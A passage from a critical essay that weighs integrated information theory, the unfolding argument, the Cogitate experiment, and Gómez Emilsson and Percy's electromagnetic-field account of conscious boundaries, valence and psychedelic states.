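The paper predicts that theorists will accept a second subject, a jump, or momentary selves, but it doesn't recommend any of these options or reject IIT. It adds that the main complexes in a healthy brain may always overlap, in which case the problem never arises in practice. Momentary selves should trouble Gómez Emilsson least, because he attributed them to Pearce's theory in 2017, and in his own 2023 proposal with Percy, each bounded pocket of the brain's electromagnetic field is also a new subject.

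The 2025 paper makes a stronger case for keeping the exclusion rule. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had suggested dropping the rule, so that conscious beings could exist inside larger conscious systems. Percy and Gómez Emilsson argue that without it, IIT theorists either can no longer explain how many units make one experience, or can explain this only by making that experience causally ineffective.

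### Brain damage, calculation and slicing

In their 2023 paper, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy objected that nobody can calculate phi for real brains. The number of candidate systems roughly doubles with every added unit, from 63 for six units to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is far more than the atoms in the observable universe. So nobody can confirm that the exclusion rule picks the part of the cortex that IIT theorists expect.

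Larissa Albantakis, one of IIT's developers, argues that small networks still support general conclusions. According to her paper *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but adds nothing to our experience because its wiring is modular and mostly runs one way. This argument is reasonable for the cerebellum, but it helps less in choosing between the visual areas alone and a larger region around them, since both have plenty of feedback.

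The other 2023 objection concerns brain damage. If an injury disables your cortex until surgeons repair it, why does your experience seem to disappear in the meantime instead of moving to the next most integrated system, such as part of the cerebellum? An IIT theorist could reply that this part already had a faint experience of its own, which was never yours and which it could not report. That reply fits the theory, but no one could check whether the experience exists.

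The sliced water computer is awkward for IIT too, although this is an inference, since in 2025 Percy and Gómez Emilsson ask only the related question of which successor a self follows when a complex splits in two. Phi depends on how units affect one another, not on how much water flows through them. Suppose the machine was one complex before the sheet was inserted. Afterwards, a cut along the sheet would not change how the units affect one another, so the whole would have a phi of 0, and each half could have as much as the original. One experience would then become two, even though no water had been added.

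IIT theorists are still in a better position than functionalists. They can count the subjects at each stage without choosing a threshold, and they can deny that the machine ever contained an hour of pain, because under IIT running the right program isn't enough to produce pain.

### Simulations and the unfolding argument

Gómez Emilsson credits IIT researchers with this last point in *Reflections on The Science of Consciousness Conference 2024* (Qualia Computing, 2024). He counts them as allies who share his "qualia formalism", the view that every experience corresponds to a precise mathematical object. He also praises them for seeing that a simulation's causal structure is very different from that of the thing it simulates, and for tracing how information flows through the hardware to rule out higher levels of integration. For example, a program may represent neurons exciting one another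 in loops while the transistors running it affect one another in a different pattern.

This doesn't rule out conscious machines. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, according to IIT, a silicon chip that physically had the causal structure of a biological network would be just as conscious as the network.

Making consciousness depend on physical structure exposes IIT to the unfolding argument, which Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, build from the following premises:

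1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they ultimately tie to people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network, in which signals run only one way, that turns the same inputs into the same outputs.
3. No experiment based on such measurements can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs.
4. Researchers can't treat a brain measure as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

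A feed-forward network has a phi of 0, which means it is unconscious according to IIT. So for every system whose reports support IIT, there could be a feed-forward twin that gives the same reports. If the twin's reports count as evidence, they refute the theory, and IIT theorists' only reason to dismiss them is IIT itself. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or outside science.

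*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) has an example with two four-unit networks. In the feedback network, each unit tends to switch on when an odd number of the other three are on. Random errors make the units between 78 and 85 per cent reliable. After two steps, the starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 cancel out, because each has reached unit 1 by two routes. Unit 1's own starting state has come back by three, so it still matters, and unit 1 matches it about 57.8 per cent of the time. The other network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before with about 69.7 per cent reliability. Two copying steps give a match with probability

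0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578.

The two networks have statistically identical inputs and outputs, but the feedback network has a phi of 0.28 bits and the chain has a phi of 0. They match only at this delay, not after one step or three. A feed-forward network would often need many more units to reproduce everything a brain does.

Isaac David, a co-author of the IIT 4.0 paper, replied to the argument at the 2024 conference. Qualia Computing reports that David "deconstructed" it by showing that IIT would find entirely different causal structures in the unfolded implementation and the original network, so IIT theorists have a principled reason to treat the two differently. But Doerig and colleagues already grant the structural difference. They ask how anyone could learn that it matters for consciousness, and David's reply, as Gómez Emilsson reports it, doesn't address that question.

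Attacking the premise about reports seems more promising. *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun, 2020) calls in its subtitle for a science "beyond functionalism/behaviorism". You know your own experience directly, and you can ask which theory best relates it to the structure of your own brain before extending that theory to robots. Critics can answer that scientists still need your report to make the comparison. Gómez Emilsson has reason to want the reply to the unfolding argument to work, since his own theory also makes consciousness depend on physical structure.

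### The remaining demands

On causal efficacy, Gómez Emilsson and Percy warned in 2023 that having the highest phi doesn't change what a system does. If another system's phi becomes higher, the subject may disappear while the same units go on affecting one another with the same probabilities. IIT's developers, however, say that only the complex, the system with the highest phi, truly exists, so we cause our actions and our neurons don't. If the neurons don't truly exist, they can't compete with pain as the cause of your hand leaving a hot pan. But an observer would predict the movement from the same probabilities whether or not the neurons exist, so the worry remains.

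*Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) reinforces the objection that IIT gives experience no role in computation. It describes a three-gate circuit with feedback and a phi above 0, and a feed-forward counterpart that passes through a matching sequence of internal states. Any extra experience in the feedback circuit makes no difference to the computation. An IIT theorist can answer that evolution favoured feedback because it needs fewer neurons. This would explain why high-phi brains evolved, but it still gives no role to how anything feels.

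The verdicts on the other demands are inferences from his criteria. IIT's developers take the existence of experience as given, and define physical existence by what a conscious observer can detect and manipulate. Like Pearce, they don't have to explain how unfeeling matter produces feeling. They still have to posit that integrated cause-effect power is experience, so they only partly explain why consciousness exists.

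IIT does better on the palette problem than functionalism or global workspace theory. Its proponents derive the feeling of spatial extent from grids of units with two-way connections. The causes and effects in these grids overlap, include and adjoin one another much as regions of visual space do. They propose that grids with one-way connections explain the feeling that time flows. Neither account covers redness or the smell of coffee. IIT also conflicts with Gómez Emilsson's use of the inverted spectrum in 2017, because it implies that two people with identical cause-effect structures would have identical experiences.

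His later demands about valence and altered states remain largely open. Albantakis and colleagues list mood among the things an experience can lack, and mention drugs and meditation as evidence that such experiences occur. In principle, a cause-effect structure should account for every property of an experience, including its pleasantness. But in the 2024 post, Gómez Emilsson calls any theory that fails to predict the hyperbolic geometry of visions on the psychedelic DMT "far from complete".

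### The Cogitate experiment

IIT has faced a more demanding experiment than most of its rivals have. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the Cogitate Consortium's test of both theories. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as a pass, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for occasional targets. The teams measured brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

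| | IIT | Global workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where researchers can decode what people see | Best at the back of the cortex; adding the front doesn't help | At the front too | Category in both; orientation clearly only at the back; adding the front didn't help |
| How activity follows the image | Lasts as long as the image | Bursts at the front when the image appears and disappears | Lasting category signals at the back; no predicted burst at the front when the image disappeared |
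| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; brief front–back links in an exploratory analysis |

IIT passed the test of duration, but only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the image stayed on screen. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although the face was still there. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the pattern that workspace theorists had predicted. Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. They treat the missing synchrony as the most direct challenge to IIT, but note that only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas involved.

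By the Bayesian standard, IIT gained little from its successes, because other theories also place consciousness at the back of the cortex. The prediction about synchrony was more distinctive, and it failed. But the experiment tested supporters' expectations about where the main complex is and how it behaves, and they could revise those while keeping phi and the exclusion rule. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for the next comparison, in monkeys and mice.

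Critics doubt that anyone can test the core of the theory. Albantakis cites Klincewicz and colleagues, who made this criticism in 2025 of "strong" IIT, the full theory of what experience is. "Weak" IIT, which only looks for brain measures that track consciousness, is easier to test. Tononi and colleagues replied the same year. Like Albantakis, they hold that we can validate any theory of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it, and must then extrapolate to other systems.

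This answer is fair, since functionalists can't check whether a water computer is in pain either. But it is convincing only if strong IIT makes risky predictions about people, and Albantakis offers one that researchers are now testing. A neuron that stays silent but could have fired should contribute to experience, so disabling it should change what someone experiences even though no activity changes. That result would be very unlikely if experience depended on neural activity alone, so finding it would be strong evidence for IIT's emphasis on causal structure. It would not confirm the exclusion rule, because a theorist could accept that silent neurons contribute to experience without holding that only the most integrated system exists.

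## How Gómez Emilsson's own proposals fare on boundaries, valence and altered states

In the 2023 paper in which they criticised IIT's exclusion rule, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also offered an alternative to it. They propose that an experience is a closed region of the brain's electromagnetic field. Gómez Emilsson came up with the physical idea, and Percy divided the boundary problem, which had been half of one question in the 2017 essay, into five:

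1. Why does an experience seem to have an absolute edge, so that a sound is either in it or not?
2. Why don't you have the experience of some smaller system inside your brain?
3. Why don't you have the experience of a larger system that includes you, such as a choir?
4. Why can't you slip into the experience of the person next to you?
5. Why does each moment of experience seem to continue the last, even though sleep and anaesthesia can interrupt the series?

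### Closed regions of a field

Theorists who identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field usually think binding is easy to explain, because a field is continuous. But the field fades with distance without ever reaching zero, so each person's field overlaps with everyone else's. Gómez Emilsson and Percy look for a boundary in the field's topology, meaning the features that survive stretching and bending. Topological segmentation would bend the field's lines until they enclose a region, much as twisting a long balloon divides it into separate chambers without adding any rubber.

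At the 2024 Tucson conference, Gómez Emilsson illustrated this with the sun, according to Qualia Computing. Magnetic field lines arch out of the sun's surface and back into it. When lines running in opposite directions press together, they can break and rejoin in a new pattern, a process called magnetic reconnection. Some then form structures that detach from the surface. Reconnection releases stored energy as solar flares and can throw billions of tonnes of gas into space, so a change in a field's topology can have physical effects.

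A closed boundary would be sharp, because a surface either closes or doesn't. This avoids the arbitrary cut-off that Gómez Emilsson and Percy object to in theories based on causal links. They also want a boundary that is the same for all observers. According to special relativity, people in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous. If two events 10 centimetres apart in your brain happen at once for you, someone walking past at 1.5 metres per second could place them about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds apart. That tiny difference would matter to a theory that binds events only when they are exactly simultaneous, but a closed surface would stay closed even though the measured times and distances shift.

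Gómez Emilsson's account of causal efficacy relies on resonance. Energy trapped in a closed region tends to vibrate in ways that depend on the region's whole shape, as a bell's note does. He argues that organisms could evolve to use this effect to act as a unit, even though their parts are spread out. The 2023 paper compares the effect to a traffic jam, which consists only of cars reacting to nearby cars but still keeps them all from going faster than 10 miles an hour.

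Gómez Emilsson and Percy accept that closed pockets of many sizes could exist, each with its own experience, though most would be rudimentary and very brief. In their illustration, yours is several centimetres across and lasts a few milliseconds before another replaces it. Only one pocket at a time encloses activity from the brain's immediate memory, so only that one has a sense of continuing. Joining two people's pockets would probably destroy the conditions that closed them.

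The appeal to memory answers several of the five questions, but it works only if no piece of activity belongs to two pockets. If small pockets can sit inside larger ones, as Gómez Emilsson and Percy allow, the same memory activity could fall inside both. They could reply that an inner pocket cuts a hole in the outer one. That would prevent the overlap, but it would make the outer subject a sort of shell.

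### Whether the brain has such regions

The proposal needs closed surfaces that field lines don't cross. The 2023 paper notes that magnetic field lines almost always close, but closed lines, such as those around a fridge magnet, don't enclose a volume any more than a loop of string does. The surfaces must also make a physical difference, yet ordinary electromagnetic fields pass through one another. Physicists need suitable materials to trap light, for example by total internal reflection.

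The comparison with the sun is also weaker than it looks. The sun's gas conducts so well, over such large distances, that it carries the magnetic field along with it. A magnetic field takes about μ₀σL² to spread through a conductor, where μ₀ is the magnetic constant, σ is the conductivity (roughly 0.3 siemens per metre for brain tissue) and L is the distance. For 10 centimetres of brain, this gives about 4 nanoseconds, roughly a millionth of a pocket's supposed lifetime. A magnetic pocket could last for milliseconds only if the brain's currents kept recreating it.

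Resonance is harder to defend, because an electromagnetic wave that fits inside a 10-centimetre pocket would oscillate hundreds of millions of times a second, whereas the brain's familiar rhythms run at about 1 to 100 cycles a second. Waves of neural activity are much slower, and one that travels at 5 metres per second could resonate across 10 centimetres at 25 cycles a second. But then the shape of the tissue and the speed of its signals explain the resonance, and the closed field boundary adds nothing to the explanation.

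Even the claim about observers needs more work. Observers in relative motion disagree about how much of a field is electric and how much is magnetic, so they can disagree about where the magnetic field lines run. The topology of a region doesn't depend on who describes it, but Gómez Emilsson and Percy have to pick out the region using quantities that all observers agree on.

Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain's fields do anything important. Christof Koch compares them to the sounds of a beating heart, which help doctors but which the body doesn't appear to use. Hunt and Jones (2023) reply in *Fields or firings?* by citing experiments on ephaptic coupling, the influence of neurons on one another through electric fields. In one, researchers cut a slice of mouse hippocampus in two. A slow wave of activity still crossed the gap until the halves were 0.4 millimetres apart, and an opposing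 electric field stopped it. The journal made the researchers repeat the experiment before publishing it. Koch remained sceptical of the statistics and the size of the effect. In another experiment, on the mouse cerebellum, the field from a single fibre briefly silenced more than a hundred cells, some nearly 60 micrometres away.

These results make it hard to deny that fields affect neurons, but they concern the strength of electric fields over less than a millimetre and don't show that a closed region several centimetres wide acts as a unit. In *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, Hunt, Jones and colleagues (2024), who are field theorists themselves, treat the role of the brain's fields as still under debate.

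Field theorists also have to explain why some of the brain's electromagnetic activity continues when experience seems to stop, as in deep sleep, anaesthesia or meditative "cessations", in which advanced meditators report that everything briefly disappears. Topology offers a possible answer, since a field can persist while its pockets change. Percy, Gómez-Emilsson and Fakhri (2024), in *Cessation states*, simulated ways this might happen and discussed them with eight people with varying experience of such states. They set out 11 predictions and called the theory speculative.

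The 2023 paper proposes a three-stage test in which researchers would model the brain's electromagnetic activity in detail, search the resulting field for closed boundaries, and use targeted pulses to break them. If the theory is right, breaking the boundary should make experience stop and return, whereas pulses elsewhere should change only the contents of experience. The boundaries should also appear at a consistent scale, somewhere between micrometres and decimetres. A thorough search that found no suitable boundaries would count heavily against the proposal.

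A pulse strong enough to reshape the field will also disturb neurons, so theorists who attribute consciousness to neural firing could predict the same blackout. This makes the pulses a less risky test than they seem. A better experiment would compare two pulses that affect firing equally, only one of which breaks the boundary. If rival theories are right, a blackout from only the boundary-breaking pulse would be very unlikely.

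### The five-step framework and the return of the binding problem

Gómez Emilsson and Percy presented a more formal version at the Models of Consciousness conference in Copenhagen in October 2026. In Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7* (2026), Gómez Emilsson lists five steps for any theory that divides the physical world into subjects:

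1. Specify the physical substrate and represent it mathematically.
2. Define how it changes.
3. Establish which transformations preserve the structure that matters.
4. Construct the segments.
5. Explain what the segments mean as experiences.

The 2023 proposal partly addresses the first two steps by specifying the electromagnetic field and the equations that govern it. It takes the last step as an axiom, identifying each pocket with a subject. The physical objections mostly concern steps 3 and 4. The framework is a real improvement because spelling out those steps would at least show whether the theory has a boundary that all observers can agree on. Gómez Emilsson adds that a plausible segmentation should allow complex internal activity, explain unity, and have effects that aren't arbitrary, though he considers some of these requirements open to dispute.

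He also describes a deeper challenge than drawing boundaries, which is explaining how activity spread across space can constitute one experience with causal power. In 2023, he and Percy relied on other field theorists' solution to the binding problem and acknowledged that their proposal depended on it. The difficulty is that a classical field has a separate value at every point. A weather map also covers a country without gaps, but nobody infers that its temperatures form a single thing.

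Gómez Emilsson says this challenge motivates the pair to explore non-classical physics, and he jokes about whether they are "coming out as quantum mind folks". If they are, he is moving back towards Pearce's quantum account of unity and faces the same problem with decoherence. They would also have to show that a quantum state ends where the field's pocket ends.

### Valence as a demand

By 2024 Gómez Emilsson's group was working on requirements for valence, which the 2017 list had left out. In Tucson that year, Asher Soryl presented a joint paper in progress, intended to catalogue the features a successful theory of valence should have. An obvious candidate is the ability to explain what a burn and a humiliation have in common.

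Michael Johnson answers with the symmetry theory of valence, in which an experience is more pleasant when the mathematical object corresponding to it is more symmetrical. Something is symmetrical if you can transform it without changing it. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and a circle looks the same after any turn.

Nobody knows which mathematical object represents an experience, so Gómez Emilsson has looked for substitutes. In 2017 he suggested measuring how well the brain's harmonics, the standing-wave patterns that its wiring favours, fit together. For example, waves at 20 and 30 cycles a second combine into a pattern that repeats every tenth of a second, while waves at 20 and 31 take a full second to repeat. The first pair is more regular, so such a measure would give it a higher score.

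Gómez-Emilsson (2024), in *Towards Computational Simulations of Cessation*, uses the theory as a premise without testing it. He notes that any measure of distance from perfect symmetry depends on the chosen mathematical description. Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *From Neural Activity to Field Topology*, writes that his group was developing measures of valence for fields but had no concrete results worth showing. In October 2026 he reported a new idea based on the Helmholtz decomposition, which splits a flow into a part that spreads out or converges and a part that swirls. The idea might fit his 2023 observation in *Key insights on 5-MeO-DMT* linking high valence to parallel "attention field lines", since a perfectly even, parallel flow neither converges nor swirls.

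The evidence he cites most often comes from the jhānas, eight stages of deep concentration in Buddhist meditation, and from 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic related to DMT. Both can produce experiences that are very simple and usually very pleasant. But the fourth jhāna is traditionally described as neither pleasant nor painful, even though it is supposed to be simpler than the blissful stages before it. A defender could reply that its peace is a subtler and greater pleasure, or that it is simpler than the earlier stages but not more symmetrical. There is no way to choose between these replies without an independent measure of symmetry.

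Gómez Emilsson also acknowledges that 5-MeO-DMT can be very unpleasant, and often traces this to a pattern of flow that is mostly coherent but "slightly off". The idea has some basis, because two nearly identical musical notes can clash more than two distant ones. But it explains nothing if researchers decide that a pattern was slightly off only after they learn that it felt awful.

To test the theory, researchers would have to choose a symmetry measure in advance, calculate it from recordings, and use it to predict how people rate their experiences. They should include simple but neutral states, such as sitting bored in a dark room, so that simplicity alone can't produce the result. If terrible states scored as high as blissful ones, that version of the theory would fail. Johnson could propose another measure, but each replacement would make the general claim less credible.

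Success would also bear on the question left over from 2017 of whether the painfulness of pain has any effect. Gómez Emilsson associates symmetrical patterns with lower energy, so a brain might move away from dissonance as a ball rolls downhill. But then the energy alone would explain the movement. Painfulness would help cause it only if painfulness were identical to the dissonance, and a correlation between ratings and recordings can't show that they are identical.

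### DMT, 5-MeO-DMT and coupled oscillators

Gómez Emilsson's demand about altered states is broader than any of the four questions of 2017. He wrote in 2024 that a complete theory has to account for every kind of experience, including the hyperbolic geometry of DMT visions. On a hyperbolic surface, seven or more equilateral triangles fit around a point, instead of the six that fit on a flat one, so the surface ruffles like the edge of a lettuce leaf. He had proposed in 2016 that DMT adds energy to the surface on which visual experience appears, making it buckle. But his boundary theory doesn't meet the demand by itself, because nothing about a closed pocket implies that its contents will look hyperbolic.

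He has made more progress with a model of visual texture. It is a grid of oscillators, each repeating its own cycle while its neighbours pull on it. If θᵢ is oscillator i's position in its cycle, or phase, and ωᵢ its natural speed, the program updates it at each time step Δt by

θᵢ(t + Δt) = θᵢ(t) + (ωᵢ + Cᵢ)Δt

Cᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ K sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Cᵢ is the average pull from the Nᵢ oscillators connected to i, and K depends on each one's distance from i. A positive K pulls two oscillators towards the same phase, and a negative K pushes them towards opposite phases. Gómez Emilsson calls the set of K values a coupling kernel.

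For example, two adjacent oscillators might have the same natural speed and start 90 degrees apart, with a time step of 0.01. With his 5-MeO-DMT value for immediate neighbours, K = 20, each moves 0.2 radians towards the other in one step, and the gap shrinks to about 67 degrees. With his DMT value, K = −10, each moves 0.1 radians away, and the gap grows to about 101 degrees. Repeated steps bring the oscillators into phase when K = 20 and into opposite phase when K = −10.

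On the full grid, distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells. Gómez-Emilsson gives these values, leaving aside some random long-range connections:

| Distance | Neighbours at that distance | K for 5-MeO-DMT | K for DMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | −10 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | −20 to +20 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 5 |

A pattern's score under a kernel is the sum of K over all 40 neighbours, with the sign reversed for neighbours in the opposite phase. The kernel favours the pattern with the higher score. The 5-MeO-DMT kernel scores 360 when the whole grid is in step and −40 for a checkerboard of opposite phases, so it strongly favours uniformity. If K at distance 3 is 0, the DMT kernel scores 120 for uniformity and 200 for the checkerboard. This fits Gómez Emilsson's description of DMT as producing "competing clusters of coherence" and 5-MeO-DMT as pulling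 everything together.

However, the DMT result depends on the adjustable value K₃, the pull at distance 3. Uniformity scores 120 + 12K₃ and the checkerboard scores 200 − 12K₃, so uniformity scores higher when K₃ exceeds about 3.3. K₃ can range from −20 to +20, so at some settings the "DMT" kernel gives the higher score to the pattern Gómez Emilsson associates with 5-MeO-DMT. Leaving K₃ adjustable is fine for an interactive demonstration, but a test of the hypothesis has to fix it first.

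In 2025 Gómez-Emilsson connected the model to topology. In two-dimensional simulations, the DMT kernel filled a magnetic field with vortices, and the 5-MeO-DMT kernel merged them into one or smoothed them away. He suggested that each vortex might act as a local observer, which could explain why people on DMT seem to meet other beings. This idea is hard to reconcile with the boundary proposal. A vortex that formed a closed pocket would be a separate subject and not part of the person's experience, and the proposal gives no reason to call a vortex an observer if it isn't closed.

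### The pilot study and the Tepoztlán retreat

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) tested the kernels in a 2025 pilot study. More than 200 people with extensive psychedelic experience looked at animations from the model and rated how "LSD-like", "DMT-like" and so on each one was. The researchers then worked out which settings predicted the ratings. According to Qualia Computing, a few features were enough to tell which drug an animation belonged to. In *QRI Research Revealed*, a fundraising post, the institute described its preliminary results as solid and promised peer-reviewed papers in 2026.

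The first formal in-person study took place at an invitation-only retreat in Tepoztlán, Mexico. QRI's *2026 Retreat* describes a planned eight-week event, from 4 May to 28 June, with a rotating cohort of 8 to 15 people. The final total was 25 participants, including physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists, artists and advanced meditators. After meditating or taking 5-MeO-DMT, they rated how closely animations made with different kernels resembled each jhāna or level of the drug they had just experienced. Two advanced meditators also interviewed people after the meditation retreat to judge which jhānas they had reached.

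QRI has published a tool for comparing the results across all eight jhānas and the levels of 5-MeO-DMT, along with essays, simulations and trip reports. According to one essay, the drug sometimes cancels the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. As of October 2026, Gómez Emilsson still planned to release a more rigorous analysis and then as much of the anonymised data as possible. Until then, outsiders can't check how much the participants agreed or how many ratings each comparison is based on.

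Gómez Emilsson has a reasonable case for using experts, because few people can recognise the sixth jhāna and there is little earlier work to build on. *Neural effects and phenomenology of nondual meditation and 5-MeO-DMT*, one of the closest studies, followed a single lama through meditation, a placebo and two doses of the drug. Gómez Emilsson also says openly that the retreat involved trying many methods to see which would work, which is a sensible way to find hypotheses.

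The reports from the Tepoztlán retreat and the 2025 pilot are poor evidence for Gómez Emilsson's proposals. Many participants at Tepoztlán helped design the methods, and the retreat plan announced the working model in advance. In one session, fifteen people went through fourteen visual stimuli together, so their descriptions weren't independent. The 2025 pilot was much larger, but Gómez Emilsson had published his DMT and 5-MeO-DMT kernels the year before, so raters who knew them could guess which animation was supposed to match which drug.

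Outside research gives the 5-MeO-DMT hypothesis only loose support. *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness*, a peer-reviewed study, found that people lost all sense of self and all other content only in the most extreme cases. That fits a model in which higher doses bring more uniformity, but it would also fit many others. Robin Carhart-Harris, who co-wrote the study, also advises QRI. For a stronger test, researchers could recruit people who don't know the theory, mix in animations from rival models, and publish the predicted kernels before collecting ratings.

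Even a successful test might be evidence only about brain mechanisms. The Bressloff–Cowan model, well known in neuroscience, derives the tunnels, spirals and honeycombs of geometric hallucinations from the wiring of the visual cortex, but it doesn't explain why anyone experiences them. One of the Tepoztlán projects extends that model. A functionalist could accept every coupling kernel as a description of how drugs change the brain's processing. The oscillators also run on a laptop, which Gómez Emilsson doesn't think has a unified experience.

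He replies that altered states may reveal the physical medium the brain computes with. A computer made of water might splash if overloaded, and he thinks DMT produces visual effects typical of nonlinear optics, where intense light changes how a material responds to it. A network trained on everyday images would not be expected to produce those effects. If blinded raters consistently preferred the optical animations, that would be some evidence about how the brain works, and it would matter to anyone who thinks consciousness depends on its physical medium. But QRI produces the animations on ordinary digital computers, so a very different medium can produce the same visual effects.
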